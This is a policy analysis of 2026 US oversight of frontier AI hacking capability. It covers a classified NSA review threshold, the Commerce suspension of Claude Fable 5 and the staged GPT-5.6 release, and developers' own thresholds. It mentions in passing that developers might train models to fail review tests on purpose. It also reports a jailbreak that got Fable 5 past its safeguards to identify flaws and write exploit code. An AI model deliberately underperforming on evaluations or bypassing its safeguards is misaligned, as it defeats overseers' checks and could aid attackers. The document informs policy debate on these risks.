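The trusted partners get a model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Developers and the government choose the partners together, and the order's only criteria for the choice are its aims of secure innovation and stronger critical infrastructure. De Mooy writes that about 100 organizations had access by early August, without any published rules on eligibility. A bank on the list could have several weeks to fix flaws before criminals get similar tools. Liu proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organization does. A company that processes payments for hundreds of banks could then qualify because of that role, and a rival left off the list could cite the same criteria.

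### What the licensing clause rules out

The order provides that nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model. The NSA therefore can't use the order to forbid a release, even if a model does extremely well on the tests.

However, the clause restricts only what officials may do under that section, not their powers under other laws. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its most capable models. A developer can lawfully ignore the framework, but it still has reason to cooperate because the government has other ways to stop it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look at how the suspension affects companies' willingness to comply.

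De Mooy explains that a president can't create new binding duties by executive order unless a statute gives him the power. President Biden's 2023 order based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act. Trump's order invokes no such statute to make developers hand over models, so it has to offer them an incentive. One possible incentive is that a company can tell customers its model has been through the government's review. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who disagrees with a designation can't sue under the order itself.

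### A threshold for cyber capability only

The benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen or was very good at manipulating people. Its scope is much narrower than that of the 2023 order, which also named weapons of mass destruction and evasion of human control, and narrower than that of the EU's Code of Practice, which covers four risks.

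Whether theft counts toward the threshold depends on the method, much as it does under the Code of Practice. Breaking into a bank's payment system is clearly a cyber capability, but persuading customers to send the money may not be, even if they lose just as much. The NSA could decide to count deception, since many intrusions begin with a deceived employee, but nobody outside the process can tell whether it has.

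Other parts of the order deal with financial crime. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under federal laws including those on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. Section 2 lists community banks among the institutions that should get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order therefore addresses AI-enabled theft by punishing thieves and helping banks defend themselves, but it does not make a model's ability to steal a reason for examining it.

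The Treasury might change this a little, since it is one of the three agencies that design the benchmark and has an obvious interest in attacks on banks. It could press for the tests to include a simulated payment network, which wouldn't require changing the order. The public wouldn't know if it had already done so.

### The framework after 1 August

The agencies met their deadline. In early August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that a meeting with industry would follow, but gave no details of the framework's contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also declined to say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

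Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing Politico, it adds that the framework would apply only to the top products of US developers. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the voluntary testing does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

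Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded the weights, so a review before release matters more for these models than for any others. The administration may have had other reasons, since it wants the world to adopt American open models and a review could delay them.

The NSA can't demand access to AI models under the order. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all of them but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

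In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disclosed that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and he called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish results or reveal whether they took part. Altman's statement shows that a leading developer used the process, but not whether Astra crossed the threshold, how long officials had it or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

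Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested records about the framework and sued to get them. Hale (2026) covered the suit on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Less than two weeks later, the government had produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), who had a copy, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the framework had been "very partly" revealed and that almost nobody knew what was in it.

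### The Commerce Department's testing centre

Before the order, the main government body for testing frontier models was a small centre in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

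The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs the Commerce office that oversees the centre, became acting director, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). The centre still had no permanent head in November.

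The centre has also stopped publishing reports on the models it tests. The administration reportedly told it to stop days after Trump signed the order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, connects those reports with the new classified benchmark in a letter to the government, *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026). The timing suggests a link, but no official explanation is public.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees might soften findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether findings had been softened if the centre doesn't publish them.

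The centre could have made up for some of the NSA's secrecy by testing the same models with unclassified methods, as it used to, and publishing the results. Without those reports, the public has to rely on developers, private evaluators and foreign institutes for evidence about what American models can do.

### The dispute over secrecy

The classified threshold makes it hard for developers to plan. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether a model will face review. A developer that can't may promise customers a release date and then learn that officials want the model for a month. Critics also often complain that nobody can comply with an unpublished threshold. This is true only in a limited sense, because the framework is voluntary and a developer can ask the government where it stands.

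Developers have no way to contest a designation, which is a more serious problem. A developer might think that the NSA's testers gave the model an unrealistic target or counted a partial success as a full one. To argue this, it would need to know what the testers did and what standard they used. De Mooy would require a written explanation, with narrow redactions for national security, and a right to appeal to another part of government.

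Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, while the White House mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that knows roughly where the threshold is can schedule its testing and releases around it, but a small firm preparing its first frontier model has to guess or hire someone who has seen the document.

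Twenty-eight organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that the government may have to withhold some portions, but they want it to publish the standards, requirements and structure of the process.

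There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A detailed list of attacks, with the models that could carry them out, would help criminals choose their tools. It could also reveal which defences the NSA considers weak. Developers who knew the exact tasks could train their models on them, and the scores would then be a less reliable measure of the models' general ability. A company hoping to avoid review might instead train its model to fail those tasks.

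A Semafor columnist offers a different defence: he thinks the government has no mature method of certifying models as safe to hide, because none exists. He compares the situation to aviation in the 1920s, before the development of the science and regulation that made flying safe. He thinks the review is useful mainly because it gives the government a head start on new capabilities for attack and defence, which any government would want to keep private.

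This may well accurately describe what the NSA gets from the process, but it weakens any claim that a completed review should reassure the public. If officials mainly want to know what a model could do for American intelligence, they can finish the review satisfied without deciding that the model is safe for anyone to use.

These arguments still allow the government to publish some information. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts secrecy for information that would help an attacker, but argues that there is no reason to conceal the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a company won approval on the merits or through political connections. They also can't tell whether the government restricted a model for political reasons. De Mooy proposes that the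 government publish each year how many models officials reviewed and how long the reviews took. Criminals would learn little from these figures.

### A public threshold with secret tests

De Mooy proposes that the government publish the level of capability that triggers review and keep its test methods classified, as US export controls have long done. The comparison is helpful but limited. Exporters can look up an encryption key's length in the product's specification, and chip makers can calculate performance from the design. But a model's hacking ability has to be measured by testing, and the result depends on the target, the tools and the effort testers put into elicitation.

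A public threshold would therefore have to describe the test conditions. For example, the government might publish a rule covering any model that takes over a simulated company network in at least 3 of 10 attempts, with no human help and within a stated computing budget. The rule could describe the kind of network and how well defended it is, while the actual networks and their flaws stayed secret. A developer could then build its own version of the test and get a fair idea of how close its model was to the threshold.

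Chance would still decide some cases. If a model has a 20% probability of success on each independent attempt, its probability of reaching three or more successes in ten attempts is:

1 − (0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ + 45 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸) ≈ 0.32

So a model whose true success rate is well below the 30% line would cross it about one time in three. If the government instead ran 100 attempts and required 30 successes, the same model would cross the line only about 1% of the time. A developer would therefore need to know the number of attempts, among other details, and publishing it would not help an attacker.

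The secret networks might also be easier or harder than the developer's imitation. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing old tests after replacing them, as examination boards do with past papers. Developers could then practise on real examples, and outside researchers could check whether the tests measured what the government claimed.

Companies also design products around public limits. After the US restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia made the A800, a chip that fell just below the limits, and officials tightened them a year later. AI developers would probably do something similar. A limit can still be useful if a developer keeps a model's hacking ability just under it, because the model is less capable than it could have been, but it fails if the developer has only taught the model to do badly on tests that resemble the published description.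 Secret tasks that change between reviews make this harder to get away with.

The middle course therefore looks better than full secrecy or full publication. It would let developers plan and give them a basis for objecting when they disagreed. Developers who can't see the secret tests would still have to trust that officials ran them properly, but independent assessors of the kind Liu proposes could check that without making the tests public.

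### Bills that would go further

Congress could make review compulsory, which the president can't do by order alone. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, still a discussion draft in July, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. De Mooy gives its threshold as 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as in the state laws. Neither her account nor the Congressional Research Service's summary mentions a power to block a release.

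The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further. As introduced, it also uses 10²⁶ operations as its trigger, but it assigns testing to the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories. Developers that deployed a covered system without taking part in the department's programme would be fined at least $1 million a day. Those that took part could lawfully deploy a model even if it performed alarmingly in every test, although the department would have the evidence and would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

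| | Trigger | Who examines the model | Power to stop release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber threshold | NSA, with Treasury and CISA | None in the order |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Independent auditors, plus security testing | None described |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ operations | Department of Energy | Only if the developer doesn't take part |
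| AI Incident Reporting Act | Report of a serious incident | Nobody before release; Commerce informs Congress | None |

Congress is also considering the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bill addresses discrimination rather than dangerous capabilities.

The two bills with compute triggers would cover large models regardless of the dangers they pose, so testers could look at biological weapons or theft as well as hacking. But the bills would miss Model B from the first table, which the order could cover if its developer took part.

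The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for legislation, though probably not for the strictest kind. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democrats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans to override a veto. Trump opposes binding AI rules, so he would probably veto anything resembling a licence. Wiblin expects more support for narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports to Congress and protection for whistleblowers.

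### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration added a second voluntary arrangement on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories promised internal controls, outside audits and board scrutiny, and the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

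The accord concerns models' propensity to act without permission more than their capabilities. Its auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended, and the companies promised to prevent their tools from hacking systems "in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). A model that could empty thousands of bank accounts for a criminal might therefore still pass such an audit.

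CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that officials and the companies agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce how its internal controls will work. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These commitments are more specific than the September promises, but the companies hire the auditors, and as of early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the results.

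Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials, and it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It has 120 days to make recommendations to the president. MeriTalk (2026) dates the task force from 4 October, which would make the recommendations due on 1 February 2027, but *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from the adoption of the task force's charter on 15 October, which would make them due on 12 February.

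The force has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report will cover more than the order's cyber threshold does, including cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Theft from banks isn't listed by name, though the advisers could treat payment systems as critical infrastructure.

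So far the force has concentrated on incidents. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of its vice chairs, is to build a system through which laboratories warn the government of breaches and other problems. Scott Kupor, another vice chair, wants officials to be able to verify companies' safety claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Two days later, however, Clayton spoke about the need for companies to report incidents, and MeriTalk reported that the force was considering mandatory reporting. That requirement would take an act of Congress unless an existing statute allows officials to demand such reports.

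## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the staged release of GPT-5.6

Ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any power to license frontier models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 customers at first, at the White House's request. Officials published no capability threshold in either case.

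### From launch to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

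That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon notified Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Anthropic's models largely because of the danger of cyberattacks on the financial system. Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every frontier model worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios.

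Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model.

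At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving access to any "foreign person", including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for all customers.

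Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for the company. But Lutnick seems to have wanted a complete shutdown. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amodei called him that night after realizing that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

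The letter covered both Fable and Mythos, though some reports mention only one. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Reports also differ on how long the suspension lasted. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after 19. Axios gives 20 days, which is right if both the first and last days count.

### What the jailbreak produced

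Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Sacks said the result enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Anthropic thought this description was badly exaggerated. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other products.

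Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. Its first public account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described only the discovery of minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit code. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive, told Axios after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Other security experts wrote to the administration that rival models had the same weakness. A US official said the government had run its own tests, but it has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether it found anything worse than Amazon did.

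### When access counts as an export

US export controls cover information as well as goods. Rozenshtein describes the "deemed export" rule of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), under which sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States counts as an export. If an engineer in California gives controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the designs legally count as exported to India. The rule does not apply when the recipient is a US citizen or permanent resident.

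Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company immediately needs a licence. BIS can send one without the public consultation that a new regulation requires, and had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, which does not readily explain why the letter also cut off Canadians.

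It is much less clear that using a model amounts to receiving technology. Rozenshtein distinguishes between a model's weights, its outputs and access to it:

- **Weights.** These are the easiest to treat as technology, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But customers of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect a developer's foreign employees.
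- **Outputs.** A reply might count as technology if it contained information needed to develop or use controlled hacking software. That could justify blocking some replies to foreigners, but it is harder to justify blocking all of them.
- **Access.** This is the broadest category and the one the letter targeted. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software remotely is not an export.

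The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power. The government's best counterargument may be that remote access allows distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on large numbers of another model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this argument weak. The deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them.

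On these arguments, the government could probably have restricted foreign access to the weights, but its power to ban all foreign use looks doubtful. Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later.

Even a valid export control would be poorly suited to preventing financial theft. A US citizen in Ohio could still use the model to steal from American banks, because no foreigner would receive anything. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely published, so they would offer little protection once a developer had released an open-weight model. Lutnick's letter did not restrict Anthropic's work on new models, except by keeping its foreign staff away from the two models it covered.

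### What changed before the models returned

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks reached an impasse by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan. Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, in a letter that allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to let its own foreign employees use it. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter left the ban on Fable 5 in place and reserved Lutnick's right to change the list "at any time".

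Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, had rejected earlier changes as inadequate. Agency heads gradually approved the revised version.

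Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. According to Mondaq, it changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' nationality, which could let it cut off only foreign users if it received a similar order. Anthropic described no change to the underlying model, so Fable 5 probably returned with the same abilities and stronger safeguards.

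### Capability, safeguards or politics

An administration official gave Axios a reason based on capability, saying that other models had not surpassed Mythos. The official added that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration until the government had strengthened its own defences. On this reading, the unwritten threshold was roughly Mythos's hacking ability, and any model that reached it needed review however good its safeguards were. That would explain why the letter also covered Mythos 5, which was never available to the public. It doesn't explain the timing, because government testers had worked with Anthropic on Fable 5 before the launch.

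The safeguards' failure explains the timing better. Officials acted the day after they heard about the jailbreak, demanded a fix, and lifted the controls once they got it. But no developer knows how to make a model that can't be jailbroken, so a rule that suspended a model after any bypass would suspend every model. A workable threshold would have to depend on how serious the bypass is.

Anthropic proposes scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they allow, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily other people could find them. The first criterion makes the same kind of comparison as the earlier tests of new and old models on mock banks. A jailbreak matters little if models that anyone can use already do as well as the jailbroken one. Going by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score very low on this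 criterion.

Some evidence also supports a political explanation. The administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune (2026).

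Some of the distrust concerned security. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that would get access to its earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan.

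The jailbreak seems to have been the immediate cause, and officials took it so seriously because of the model's capability. Distrust of Anthropic probably made the response harsher. A published threshold could address capability and safeguards, and Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could issue a control listing the technical parameters that concern it. A threshold offers little protection against political motives unless officials must also give reasons that others can check.

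### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release while the administration was still building its testing framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the request pre-emptive. Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that the company would comply, according to The Information.

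The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman wrote to employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer. It said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers and people defending computer systems.

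The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Officials had agreed to it after technical testing and talks with OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman as saying the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth". Neither side publicly explained what the changes were or what result would have kept the model back. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) denied that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company did not need permission.

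That is formally correct, since OpenAI had no licence requirement to satisfy. But when OpenAI agreed to the limits, its main rival's best models were offline under government order. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, openly made the connection in July, when he told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026).

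### Speed and fair procedure

The case for acting first is that access to a dangerous capability is hard to undo. If a jailbreak did let foreign hackers use Mythos-level abilities, they could keep attacking throughout a month of public consultation. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* therefore calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative choice, with the technical merits to be argued later. Officials may also have good reason to keep the details private, since fully explaining the jailbreak could teach people to use it. Having discretion also allowed them to restore Mythos 5 to selected organizations before they were satisfied with Fable 5.

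Critics object mainly to the lack of notice, evidence and means of appeal. Anthropic's customers had no warning. The company said that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Kessler told the committee that BIS had relied on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review, because "is informed" letters don't require it. De Mooy notes that there was no defined process for restoring customers' access to the models. For GPT-5.6, she adds, nobody had defined when the review period started, what could extend it or what would happen when it ended.

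Members of both parties objected. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that major policies were being made through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that even Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned after the request to OpenAI that the country departed from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

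Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a transparent and fair process. Such a statute could still allow emergency action. It might, for example, let officials suspend a model for seven days on their own judgement, but require written evidence, reviewed by a judge with security clearance, for a longer suspension. Under that rule, the Commerce Department could still have acted on 12 June, but to extend the suspension past 19 June, it would have had to show a judge what its tests had found.

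## The developers' own thresholds: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

State laws and the EU's Code of Practice leave developers to set their own capability thresholds, and officials often start from the developers' tests. The two most prominent cases of 2026 were Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. In April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, although the company's policy had no threshold for hacking. OpenAI had a written threshold, announced on 1 September that Astra had crossed it, and released the model two days later with limits on its cyber abilities.

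### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

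A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that stop attackers from operating on a larger scale. It might automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with decent defences, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real attacks. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

1. With suitable tools and no human intervention, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
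2. It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

Both levels are meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* used the same money figure. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the minimum is 200 times the figure in California's SB 53. A thief who took $5,000 from each account would have to empty 40 million accounts to steal $200 billion. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the gravest risks get enough attention, and that its other safeguards also deal with smaller harms.

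OpenAI identifies the abilities that could lead to a loss that large, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend, and tests for those abilities. Testers don't have to show that a model could cause the loss itself. They start with automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and treat its score as a lower bound on what it can do. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results, may ask experts to investigate further, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

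### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for new kinds. The third concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, and the fourth the automation of research. None concerns cyberattacks, so the policy never requires Anthropic to hold back a model because it is good at hacking.

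Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. It deliberately doesn't use a statutory definition, and it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which draws on frontier safety laws. Understanding how these companies handle the risk of a billion-dollar theft therefore requires reading these documents as well as their best-known safety policies.

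The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a cyber level, which a model reaches if it helps attackers with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Before Google makes such a model generally available, it must prepare a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and get an internal governance body to accept it. Google's level and OpenAI's two levels therefore set conditions on release, but each company decides for itself whether it has met them.

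### Mythos Preview and its widening circle

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic kept most of the details private until the software's makers could fix the flaws, so at first outsiders could check only a few of these claims.

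Later counts support them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that organizations with access to Mythos models found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of these vulnerabilities were of critical or high severity. The numbers come from Anthropic and its partners. Finding a flaw is also easier than taking over a defended network, which the UK's AI Security Institute tested separately. In August, Anthropic still regarded Mythos Preview as an unusually large advance. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company had by then built a successor to Mythos 5 that it described as a smaller leap.

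Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for organizations that secure important software. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. The programme had grown to about 160 organizations by the June suspension. The public waited about nine weeks for a Mythos-class model, until Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June.

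On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced Glasswing and a second scheme for vetted professionals with a single programme of three tiers, each lifting more of the blocks. Anthropic measured the tiers' effect on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, by giving it five attempts at each of ten multi-stage hacking challenges.

| Level of access | Work it allows | Challenges completed, out of 50 attempts |
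|---|---|---|
| General public | Code review, fixing known flaws | 0 |
| Defense Access | Also investigating incidents and analysing malware | 4 |
| Red Team Access | Also simulated attacks on systems the user may test | 34 |

The model was the same in each row, so the differences come from the safeguards. A criminal would also try to disguise the request, so the zero in the first row is less reassuring than it looks.

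The third tier, Specialized Access, is for a few organizations permitted to test high-risk systems, including interbank transfer infrastructure, power grids and flight systems. Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together. This tier is the closest Anthropic comes to a threshold for financial theft. But it restricts who may use an ability rather than how capable a model may be, and Anthropic's stated concern is disruption that could affect lives or markets.

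### Astra's path to Critical

OpenAI's models improved quickly at hacking before Astra. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest with hidden targets. A later model scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

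On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. This was a tentative inference from only a few days of preliminary results and some expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model with tools.

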